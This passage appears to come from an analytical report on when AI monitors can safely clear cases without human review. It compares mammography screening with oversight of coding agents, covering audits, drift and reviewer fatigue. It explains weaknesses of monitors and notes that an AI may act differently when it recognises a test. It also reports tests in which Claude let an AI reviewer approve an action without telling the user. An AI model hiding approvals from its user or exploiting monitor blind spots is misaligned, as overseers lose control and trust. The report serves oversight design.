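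The pattern in public code is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations. The human review rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

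### Approving an agent's actions

The user of a coding agent is often its only reviewer and can turn that review off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use its agent Claude Code, which at the time required approval for each action by default. Newer users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent dataset, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns.

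Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval when an action can't be undone, since the user may see a deletion, for example, only after it has happened. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models are irreversible.

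In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check, rather than approval prompts, the default in Claude Code on most paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of prompts. In a test, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers blocked six of the 116 that the check missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

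This is the most direct evidence so far that a form of human review added almost nothing. It comes from a company with a commercial interest in the answer, which also reports that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. The result also concerns only one kind of review, a stream of prompts about single commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they may review better when prompts are less frequent and concern larger decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

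Users can at least see a change of default, but an AI reviewer can also approve actions without their knowledge. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes tests in which Claude, with an action set to "Needs approval", sometimes let an AI reviewer approve it without telling the user. The example was harmless, creating a draft email, but a user who believes she approves everything has no reason to check for actions approved without her.

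### Signs that a cut has gone too far

Less review can be the right choice, and the time it frees can go to harder cases. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital wants to give the freed appointments to patients with suspected cancer and those waiting for eczema and psoriasis treatment. In the worked example, the engineer could spend her 250 saved minutes on the 150 commands she still sees. To make up for the harm in the newly cleared band, she would have to catch 93% of the harmful commands among those 150 instead of 80%. A company can test whether she does, but it shouldn't assume so, because people don't automatically shift their attention to harder work. In Anthropic's data on agents built by its customers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step of a long task is impractical.

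One warning sign is a deferral rate that falls on busy days while the mix of risk scores stays the same, which would show that the threshold depends on workload. Another is a higher rate of harm in a random sample of cleared cases than the company assumed when it cut review. In the example with $2 reviews, the monitor should clear a band only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the commands in that band are harmful.

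Where the people affected can appeal, successful appeals are another sign. ProPublica reports a congressional committee chair's figures for a different Cigna process, which handles requests for advance approval under its Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five denials, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. A low number of appeals is less informative. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal the batch denials, and former employees said many people pay a small bill to avoid the trouble.

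When a cleared case turns out to be harmful, the organisation can test whether human review would have helped by mixing the case with ordinary ones and giving them to reviewers who don't know the outcome and work under their normal time limits. If most reviewers catch the harmful case, the cut in review probably let the harm through. If hardly any do, restoring the old review would have taken time without preventing the harm.

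## Why can clearing cases look safe when harm is rare?

When harm is rare, a filter can clear thousands of cases, almost none of them harmful, even if it can't distinguish harmful cases from safe ones. In Córdoba, standard double reading found cancer in 6.3 of every 1,000 women. If the programme had cleared exams at random instead of using the software, about 993.7 of every 1,000 cleared exams would still have been free of known cancer. The low base rate alone would have produced a negative predictive value of 99.4%.

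### A lottery as the baseline

Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, give the formula behind this result:

*negative predictive value = Q ÷ (Q + L)*

Q is the odds against disease before any test, about 158 to 1 in Córdoba. L is the share of diseased cases that the filter clears, divided by the share of healthy cases that it clears. A filter that clears cases at random clears both groups at the same rate, so L is 1 and the negative predictive value is 158 ÷ 159, or 99.4%. A perfect filter clears no diseased cases, so L is 0 and the negative predictive value is 100%. The difference between a random filter and a perfect one is therefore only 0.6 percentage points.

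*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports how many cancers were in the 70% of Norwegian exams that a skilled AI system scored lowest. The table compares clearing those exams with clearing the same number at random. The cancer counts include interval cancers as well as those found at screening, which makes the base rate 7.7 per 1,000.

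| | Lottery | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared | about 712,000 | about 712,000 |
| Cancers among them | about 5,450 | 732 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Missed cancers per 1,000 cleared exams | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 90.6% |

The AI would miss about 4,700 fewer cancers than the lottery, yet their negative predictive values differ by only 0.7 of a percentage point. Sensitivity and misses per 1,000 cleared exams show the difference clearly. But sensitivity means little without the share of exams cleared, since a lottery that clears only 2% of exams has a sensitivity of 98%. Misses per 1,000 cleared exams also have to be compared with the base rate, because one miss per 1,000 is good when the base rate is 7.7 per 1,000 but no better than a lottery when the base rate is 1 per 1,000.

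A high base rate can also make a good filter look bad. If the Norwegian software worked equally well in a clinic where 10% of patients had cancer, its negative predictive value would be about 98.5%, which is lower than the lottery's negative predictive value in screening.

### Missed by the AI, or missed anyway

Of the 732 cancers in the Norwegian exams that the AI would have cleared, 625 were interval cancers, which radiologists had also missed. It therefore seems unfair to blame all 732 on clearing. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* gives a way to separate the misses that clearing causes from those that would have happened anyway. The researchers applied it to 114,229 exams from one US centre, including 864 with a cancer diagnosed within 12 months. They scored each exam with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast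 cancer over the next year.

With a threshold of 0.20, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The software clears 85,220 exams, which cuts the caseload by 75%.
2. Those exams contain 223 cancers, a rate of 0.26%. The researchers call this the gross false omission rate.
3. Radiologists had also missed 82 of the 223. Subtracting them leaves 141 cancers that clearing would cause the programme to miss, or 0.17% of cleared exams.
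4. Radiologists had missed another 66 cancers in the exams that the software would defer. They might find some of these if they had fewer exams to read and more of them contained cancer. If they found 30%, or 20 cancers, the net loss would fall to 121, or 0.14%.

With a threshold of 0.05, the software clears 41,127 exams (36%) containing 49 cancers, 30 of which radiologists had found. Radiologists had also missed 129 cancers in the deferred exams, and finding 30% of those (about 39) would more than offset the 30 lost. The researchers therefore estimate that caseload could fall by 36% with no additional missed cancers.

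That estimate depends on the 30%, which the researchers say is hypothetical. The programme breaks even at 23%. If radiologists found only 10% of the cancers they used to miss, the programme would miss 17 more cancers than before. At the higher threshold, no improvement would be enough, because even finding all 66 previously missed cancers would leave 75 extra misses. The framework is still useful because it identifies the number a programme would have to measure before relying on the trade-off.

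The 0.20 threshold comes from Youden's J, a standard method for picking the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The researchers call it mathematically optimal, but it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. Here, one point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers and one point of specificity is about 1,134 exams without cancer, so the method treats one missed cancer as no worse than 131 unnecessary readings. Fan and colleagues use an estimate drawn from how US radiologists behave, in which finding a cancer is worth as much as sparing 162 healthy women a recall. A recall takes far more of everyone's time than a reading does, so by that standard Youden's J gives much too little weight to a missed cancer.

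### What a clean record proves

An AI company will usually have less data than a screening programme. Its engineers may check some cleared commands and find nothing wrong with any of them. In medicine, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the miss rate after such a result. If nobody finds a miss in *n* checked cases, the true miss rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent cases all being clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

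Drug safety regulators require this calculation when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a study reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a reviewer catches only four in five harmful cases, the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*.

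Suppose reviewers check 3,000 cleared cases and find no misses. The rule puts the miss rate below 1 in 1,000. In breast screening, that would be strong evidence of skill, because 3,000 exams cleared at random would contain about 19 cancers. For much rarer harms, the same result is almost no evidence of skill, as the second column shows.

| Actual rate of harm among cleared cases | Chance that 3,000 checks find nothing | Clean checks needed to rule out this rate | Time at one minute per check |
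|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 3,000,000 | 50,000 hours |

If one command in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that clears commands at random would pass this audit 97% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take one person nearly three years of full-time work. Even then, the audit would show only that harm is no more common among the cleared commands than in the whole stream, not that the monitor has any skill. Rates this low still matter at scale. People and programs query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), and at a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million harm happens a thousand times.

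A trial with many participants can also seem to prove more than it does. The Córdoba trial had 31,000 women but only about 200 cancers, and only those cancers can be used to test how often the software misses cancer. If the software had deferred all 200, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. It actually cleared 11 of the 198 cancers that standard reading found, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 9%, by an exact calculation.

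That exact calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, replaces the rule of three once reviewers find any misses. The upper limit is about 4.7/*n* after one miss and 6.3/*n* after two. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter 99% version to test software that clears mammograms. In one Canadian dataset, the software cleared about 947 of 4,797 exams, and the upper limit on the cancer rate among those cleared was 0.70%. This corresponds to one missed cancer, so the limit is more than six times the observed rate of 0.11%.

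Shafie and colleagues count each exam once, however many images it contains, because images of the same woman are not independent and counting them separately would make the limit look tighter than it is. An AI company could easily make the mistake of counting every command separately. If 3,000 audited commands come from 60 tasks, and one bad plan would affect every command in a task, the company has closer to 60 observations than 3,000. With 60 observations, the rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 20.

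Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean safety test should change someone's mind. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If a test of 520 prompts finds no harmful output, they should still give the worse rate a 44% chance. If the two rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result leaves the worse rate only a 7% chance. Clean tests are therefore good evidence about common harms, and Kaur objects to critics who call safety benchmarks close to worthless. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure as long as the harm rate in question is above about 1 in 750.

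### When one miss outweighs the rest

All these calculations count every miss equally, but missed cancers vary in severity. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* describes the seven cancers that software would have missed by clearing about half of a set of exams. Three were small, slow-growing tumours with an excellent outlook. Three others measured 20 mm, and one of those had an aggressive grade.

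Even the worst of these misses harms one woman and her family. Her cancer may still be found later, since the Córdoba programme invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, and some women notice symptoms sooner. Because the harm from each miss is limited, a screening programme can give it a large but finite weight, such as 162 false recalls or 1,000 readings, and choose a threshold. The total harm can still be large if a fault makes the software clear the same kind of tumour in thousands of women.

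An AI agent's mistakes may have no such ceiling. In the earlier example, the lowest-risk band held 600 commands a day, of which 1 in 100,000 did $25,000 of harm. The company was right to clear them because a $1 check saved only $0.20 on average. Suppose instead that one in every thousand of those harmful commands costs $1 billion, perhaps because it destroys a customer's records and all the backups. The rate of harm is unchanged, but the expected loss per command rises by $10. An engineer who catches four in five harmful commands would now save about $8 per check, so the company should review the entire band.

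The company would probably never learn this from its own records, because the disastrous command turns up once in 100 million. Ruling out a rate that high would take 300 million checks that found no such command, or more than 1,300 years at 600 commands a day. Until the disaster happened, every harmful command in the records would have cost $25,000, so the company would underestimate its average loss by a factor of about 40.

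One objection is that anyone can imagine a billion-dollar disaster behind any command, so if an invented probability is enough to require review, the company can never clear anything. This is a good reason to judge severity by what a command is able to do. A command that only reads a file in a test folder can't destroy the backups, whatever its suspicion score. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its agents' actions are irreversible, so reviewing all of them might be practical, though an action that looks reversible can still leak a password. The company can also limit the loss directly, for example by keeping backups that the agent has no permission to delete. The harm from a missed command would then be limited, more like the harm from a missed cancer, and the company could set a review threshold in the ordinary way.

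### Auditing cleared cases at random

When harms are not so rare, people can best find out what a filter misses by reviewing a random sample of the cases it cleared. If engineers instead choose the cleared commands that look odd to them, they can't estimate how often the filter misses harm, and they will tend to overlook the same things as a monitor that scores oddness.

The cost depends on the rate of harm the company needs to rule out. In the example with $2 reviews, it should clear the second band only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its commands are harmful. An engineer who catches four in five harmful commands would need 37,500 reviews that find no harm to show this. The band has 250 commands a day, so she would have to read all of them for five months, at a cost of $75,000. Even if the true rate were 1 in 12,500, low enough to justify clearing, she would have only about a 9% chance of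 finding no harm in those reviews. A company that insists on this standard of proof will often keep reviewing commands that it could safely clear.

A small audit is much better at detecting a monitor that has failed badly. If one in 50 of the commands it clears is harmful, an engineer who checks 300 cleared commands at random will almost certainly find at least one. At a minute per command, the check takes five hours, which most companies could manage every month.

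An audit also misses whatever the auditor misses. In the Norwegian data, the exams the software would have cleared included 732 cancers, and the two radiologists who originally read those exams found 107 of them. An audit based on their readings would have put the miss rate at 0.15 per 1,000 cleared exams, but the rate including interval cancers was 1.03. Some of the other cancers were probably not visible yet, so no auditor could have found them. Fan and colleagues point out that finding out whether women who were not recalled had cancer is difficult and costly, since most have no follow-up exam. An auditor who has read thousands of harmless commands in a row may also miss more than usual.

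### Planting known cases

An alternative is to mix known harmful cases into the stream and count how many the filter clears. Anthropic tested its automated check for Claude Code this way. If a monitor defers all of 300 planted harmful commands, the rule of three puts the share it misses below 1%. If 1 in 100,000 real commands were harmful, collecting 300 harmful ones would take about 30 million commands, and someone would have to identify them.

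Kaur's calculations show why such concentrated tests are efficient. In her hypothetical example, a dangerous model misbehaves on the concentrated test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. On an ordinary benchmark, the dangerous model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one once in 2,000. One clean run of the concentrated test gives as much evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts from the benchmark.

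But the result applies only to harmful cases like the planted ones. Kaur lists two conditions that a larger sample can't guarantee. The test inputs must represent those the system will get in use, and the system must pass because of a general property, not because it is familiar with the test. Screening researchers can largely meet the first condition because they test software on real cancers, and next year's tumours will mostly look like them. One public dataset that Shafie and colleagues use has cancer in about 4% of exams, several times the usual rate, but its tumours still came from real patients.

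AI companies have few confirmed disasters to copy, so their engineers have to invent the harmful cases they plant to test a monitor. They will include the deletion of a live database, for example, but the monitor's developers have probably thought of that too. A harmful plan that nobody anticipated will be in neither the planted set nor the monitor's training data, and an AI system may behave differently if it recognises a test. A monitor could therefore catch all 300 of 300 planted cases and still miss most of the harm that actually occurs.

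Random audits don't have this weakness, because they sample what the agent does, but they need far more reviews to find rare failures. A company can combine the two by adding each real failure an audit finds, and variations on it, to the planted set. This would gradually make the planted cases more realistic for failures common enough for an audit to find.

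## Do deferral thresholds stay valid after they are set?

Audits and planted cases measure a filter at one moment. The same threshold can later behave differently, which researchers call drift. This can happen when a hospital buys new machines, a developer updates the model, or reviewers get better or worse at their work. Managers may also deliberately move the threshold because too many cases are reaching people. The evidence is strongest for drift caused by new machines and weakest for managers moving the threshold.

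### New machines, old threshold

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software as a possible replacement for the second radiologist in UK screening. They chose its threshold using mammograms from around 2016, then ran the software on 9,266 exams at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting anyone's care. The threshold determined whether the AI would recommend a recall, not whether a person would review the exam, but it can go out of date in the same way as a deferral threshold.

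Within about two weeks, the threshold was clearly wrong. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The software still ranked exams as well as before. Given one breast with cancer and one without, it scored the one with cancer higher about 98% of the time in both the old and new exams. But its scores had shifted upwards, so a cut-off that suited the old exams now flagged far too many women.

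Kelly and colleagues blame the eight-year gap between the two sets of exams. They write that changes in machine type doubled the recall rate, but their measurements support a somewhat weaker claim. In the older exams, the AI flagged 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on its predecessor, a rise of about 73%. The rates in live use were nearly double the earlier average of 6.5%, but the mix of cases may have changed as well as the machines.

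The human readers had also become more specific, meaning they flagged fewer healthy women, especially at one of the two services. The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to stay close to the first reader's. A threshold chosen that way can go out of date when the readers change, even if the software and the images stay the same.

In London, the old threshold sent people too many cases. A Swiss study found that a threshold could also send too few from one make of machine. In that study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software on 22,673 stored exams, scoring each from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. They compared a single threshold of 23 with a separate threshold for each machine. In the table, a missed cancer is one that radiologists had found at screening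 and the AI did not flag.

| Machine | Flagged, single threshold | Cancers missed | Flagged, own threshold | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens (own threshold 37) | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| Philips (own threshold 16) | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |
| GE (own threshold 30) | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| All | 18.6% | 16 of 115 | 12.7% | 14 of 115 |

With the single threshold, the AI missed more than a third of the cancers on Philips machines and about one in twenty on the others. A manager who saw only the share of exams flagged might have concluded that the software worked best on the Philips machines, because it created the least work there. People soon complain when drift sends them too many cases, but drift that clears too many looks like improved efficiency.

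Separate thresholds cut the flagged exams by nearly a third, from about 4,200 to 2,900. But radiologists in the existing programme discussed only 1,425 exams (6.3%) at consensus meetings, so discussing every exam the AI flagged would still double that work. A separate threshold also didn't fully fix the results on Philips machines, where the AI still missed about a quarter of the cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that the developer trained the software on too few Philips images, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines. The numbers of cancers are small. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same exams, so the thresholds would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

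The programme's staff had not known about these differences, although the software was licensed for all three machines. A company that uses one monitor for several AI agents could miss similar differences. A suspicion score of 15 might mean a different level of risk for a database command than for an email, so the company should audit cleared cases separately for each agent and kind of task.

### A new version of the software

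An update to the AI can change what its scores mean even if the mammography machines and the women screened stay the same. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, the software used in MASAI and Córdoba, on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams. From their counts, we can calculate what each version would have missed under the Córdoba rule, which clears exams scoring 1 to 7.

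| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared | 80,136 | 80,483 |
| Cancers found at screening among them | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers among them | 61 | 67 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The newer version is better at this threshold because it would have cleared 22 fewer of the cancers that radiologists found, while saving almost the same amount of work. The negative predictive value barely differs between the two versions, as is usual when the base rate is low.

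The improvement was not uniform, however. Under the MASAI rule, only exams scoring 10 keep a second reader. The update moved 58 of the 737 cancers found at screening up to a score of 10, but moved 11 others down from it. In three of those 11, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it. The total hardly changed, but nearly a quarter of these women would have had a different number of readers.

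The meaning of individual scores also changed. Under the old version, 5,930 exams scored 2, and one of those women had a cancer found at screening or in the following two years. Under the new version, 10,684 exams scored 2, and 15 of those women did. Most of the 15 were interval cancers, which may not have been visible on the mammogram. But a programme that had judged a score of 2 almost perfectly safe from experience with the old version would, after the update, have been relying on evidence about different software.

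According to Larsen and colleagues, MASAI used version 1.7, and version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024. The trial's final results on interval cancers came out more than a year later. Larsen and colleagues think the newer version might help radiologists find even more cancers than they did in MASAI, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that its effect on recalls is unknown. Of the women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be healthy, 31.4% scored 10 under the new version and 25.2% under the old one. Radiologists who trust the score may recall more healthy women.

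### Reviewers who tire or improve

The deferral rule compares the AI's expected loss with the reviewer's, so the right threshold also depends on how well the reviewer is performing at the time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. With a fixed threshold, the system would defer to them as if they were equally reliable at both times.

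The paper's method changes when the AI defers but not how it classifies cases. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a work session, so the rule can differ between the fifth case and the fortieth. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. It takes in whether the reviewer was right on the latest deferred case with a known answer. Both versions apply the ordinary deferral rule to the reviewer's current accuracy.

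The researchers tested the method on simulated reviewers. In a task of sorting everyday images, these reviewers copied the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell sharply late on, the method raised the joint accuracy of AI and reviewer from 90.4% to nearly 94%. For another, the gain was only about one percentage point. The researchers found similar gains when they replayed the annotators' real answers, though with 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance. For a chest X-ray test, they took a pattern of fatigue over the working week from a study of trainee radiologists and exaggerated it to make differences between methods easier to see. The gain in that test is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital should expect.

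Most of the improvement came from learning when reviewers usually tire. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback was more useful when the reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it added at most about 0.6 points in the reported tests. A company could probably get much of the benefit from a good record of how its reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift, without scoring each person continuously.

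The researchers warn that when the system estimates that the reviewer is less reliable, it takes over more cases, which reduces human oversight if the system itself is wrong. They want reviewers to keep the power to override it. The system can also keep underestimating a reviewer who has recovered, because it learns about her only from the cases it defers and may defer too few to detect the change. Sending her an occasional extra case would help.

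The earlier example shows how this could happen with an AI agent. Reviewing a command in the second-lowest risk band saves $1.60 on average if the engineer catches four in five harmful commands. If she is tired and catches only two in five, it saves $0.80. A review costs $1, so under the rule the monitor should now clear all 250 commands a day in that band. But the rule covers only two options, the AI's answer and this reviewer's. The company could also let her rest, bring in a colleague, or pause the agent until the morning. These options are better if the purpose of review is to check the AI, because the rule gives the agent the most freedom when its reviewer catches the fewest harmful commands.

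The system also needs a record of when the reviewer was right. The researchers had correct labels for their images, but a company often has only the AI's judgment to compare with the engineer's. If the system counts each disagreement as her mistake, an agent that is wrong more often will make her look less reliable, and the monitor will send her fewer of the agent's commands.

Reviewers can also improve, for example as people who rate AI outputs gain practice, and an old threshold may then clear cases that they could now judge well. The human readers in the UK study are evidence of a change in that direction, but no one has tested this method with working clinicians.

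### Moving the threshold to suit capacity

Higher review costs give managers a reason to clear more cases, but there is little direct evidence of how often managers change a threshold for that reason. The UK study comes closest, because its researchers included staffing limits in their rule for setting the threshold. They looked for the most sensitive threshold that would have the AI flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did and keep arbitration cases, where a panel settles disagreements, below 2.5 times the usual number.

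These limits matter because using the AI can add arbitration work. In a simulation that replaced one of the two readers with the AI, ordinary readings fell by 46% but arbitration readings rose by 60%. Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration, so the extra work would fall on fewer people.

After the first two weeks, Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold. At one service, the AI then flagged 6.7% of women and the first reader flagged 4.7%, which just met the first condition. At the other, the AI flagged 10% and the first reader 4.7%, which still did not meet it.

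This adjustment was open and reasonable, but a threshold that researchers describe as "recalibrated" may partly reflect how many staff are available. A company could record both the threshold that its estimates of harm support and the one that its current staff can handle. A gap between them would show how much risk the company is accepting because it has too few reviewers.

### Models replaced before the results are in

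AI oversight has to cope with much faster change than breast screening does. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks language models on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

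A company doesn't have to change models whenever a competitor takes the lead, so the gaps between one developer's releases are a better guide to how soon a threshold may expire. Epoch AI's table lists Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, with gaps of about ten, ten and six weeks.

In the earlier example, an audit to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 in one band of commands took five months. If a company had started such an audit when Opus 4.5 came out, two successors would have been released before it finished. If the company had moved to each new version, it would not have reviewed enough commands from any single version to rule out that rate. At 250 commands a day, the engineer could check 12,250 in seven weeks, and finding no harmful commands would then rule out only rates above about 1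 in 3,300.

A larger company could collect commands faster, but would still have to pay people to review them, and pay them again for each version. More commands also don't help with harm that takes months to surface, such as a hidden fault in a program. Screening programmes have the same problem with interval cancers, which take about two years to count, but breast cancer changes little in that time.

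Replacing the monitor and replacing the agent cause different problems. A new monitor is like a new version of Transpara. The company can run it on stored commands whose outcomes are known, as Larsen and colleagues did with old mammograms, and look for harmful commands that now score below the threshold. A new agent changes the cases themselves, which has no real equivalent in screening because a software update doesn't change the kinds of tumour women develop. The stored commands came from the old agent, and nobody yet knows what harm the new one will do or how the monitor will score its harmful commands.

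The company can avoid some of this by staying with an older agent while it finishes an audit. It then gives up the new agent's improvements, possibly including safety improvements. Waiting may still be the right choice if the agent can do irreversible damage.

### Recalibrating with and without outcomes

The most reliable way to reset a threshold is to collect new cases, find out which were harmful, and choose the cut-off that catches the required share of the harmful ones. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring an AI's sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 exams, for each group of women. Their live study had 73 cancers, so a fall in the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 80% would have meant about seven more missed cancers, which is hard to tell from chance.

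In the running example, the agent issues about 15 harmful commands every hundred days. Collecting 150 would take nearly three years, even if the company identified every one. Engineers can plant 150 test cases in an afternoon, but only of kinds they have thought of.

Because cancer outcomes arrive so late, Kelly and colleagues reset their threshold using the recall rate. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, developed a more systematic method that also needs no outcomes. It works by matching percentiles:

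1. Record how the AI's scores are spread across a reference set of exams from the old scanner.
2. Collect scores for a few hundred exams from the new scanner.
3. Convert each new score to the reference score at the same percentile, and keep the old threshold.

In their tests, 250 exams from a new scanner were usually enough, and 500 gave nearly the best possible results. Many screening sites perform that many exams in a few days. On one unfamiliar make of scanner, sensitivity and specificity added up to about 130% before the correction and 165% after it. On two other makes, the total barely changed, but the correction restored the intended balance between the two measures.

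The method works only if the AI still ranks the new cases well, because matching percentiles never changes their order. This probably limits how much it could help on the Swiss programme's Philips machines. The base rate must also stay roughly the same, which a company that has just replaced its agent can't assume, although neighbouring screening programmes often can.

Suppose 15% of the old agent's commands scored above the threshold of 20, and 30% of the new agent's do. Matching percentiles would bring deferrals back to 15%. That is the right correction if scores rose only because the new agent's style is unfamiliar to the monitor, but it hides a real increase if the new agent is attempting more harmful commands. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest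 waiting a few days so that a person can investigate. For an AI agent, the safer policy is to keep deferring the extra commands during that time.

Companies can at least automate an alarm for changes in the deferral rate. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to borrow control limits from manufacturing, where staff set a normal range for a measurement and investigate when it moves outside that range. A fall in deferrals should prompt an investigation as well as a rise. But the UK recall rates varied a great deal from week to week, so limits narrow enough to catch slow drift would also raise many false alarms.

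### Agreeing on changes in advance

A developer of medical AI can't always change a threshold freely, because regulators control changes to approved devices. Kelly and colleagues, and Roschewitz and colleagues, point to plans agreed with the regulator beforehand that specify which changes the developer may make later and how it must test them. Some developers already test again after updates. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes software that was updated nine months into live monitoring. A new calibration test then showed slightly better accuracy than before.

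An AI company could write a similar plan for its monitor. Before each new version goes live, engineers would run it on stored commands and planted cases, and examine every harmful command whose score had fallen. Before each new agent goes live, they would lower the threshold or review every command for a fixed period. In the running example, reviewing all 1,000 commands a day would take about 17 hours, or just over two full-time engineers. If they found no harmful commands in a week, they could rule out only harmful-command rates above about 1 in 1,900, so the plan would also need a limit on how quickly the threshold could rise after that.

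Such a plan requires someone with the authority to enforce it. It offers little protection if the team that wants to release a new agent can also rewrite the tests. The company must also foresee what will change, which is harder for an agent that might gain new tools or abilities than for a scanner.

Finally, the plan needs a fallback in case the new version fails its tests. The Swiss programme could stop using AI on its Philips machines and rely on its two radiologists, because they were still reading every exam. A company that has cut its review team may have to keep the old agent running or pause the work.

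## How well do people review the cases that still reach them?

The deferral rule needs a figure for how often the reviewer is right. In the running example, the engineer catches four in five of the harmful commands she sees. Using that figure means assuming that she looks carefully, makes up her own mind and has kept her skills. Medical researchers have tested all three assumptions and found that a reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on how rare harm is and what the AI shows the reviewer.

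### Looking for something that is rarely there

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one. They missed 16% when a tenth of displays did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes the usual explanation, that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. Fleck and Mitroff suggested instead that people get used to pressing the "nothing there" key and press it even after seeing the target.

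A radiologist writing a report is less likely to make that kind of slip, so a test in a working clinic is more informative. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months. With these included, about 1% of the exams showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Months later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 exams in one laboratory session and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

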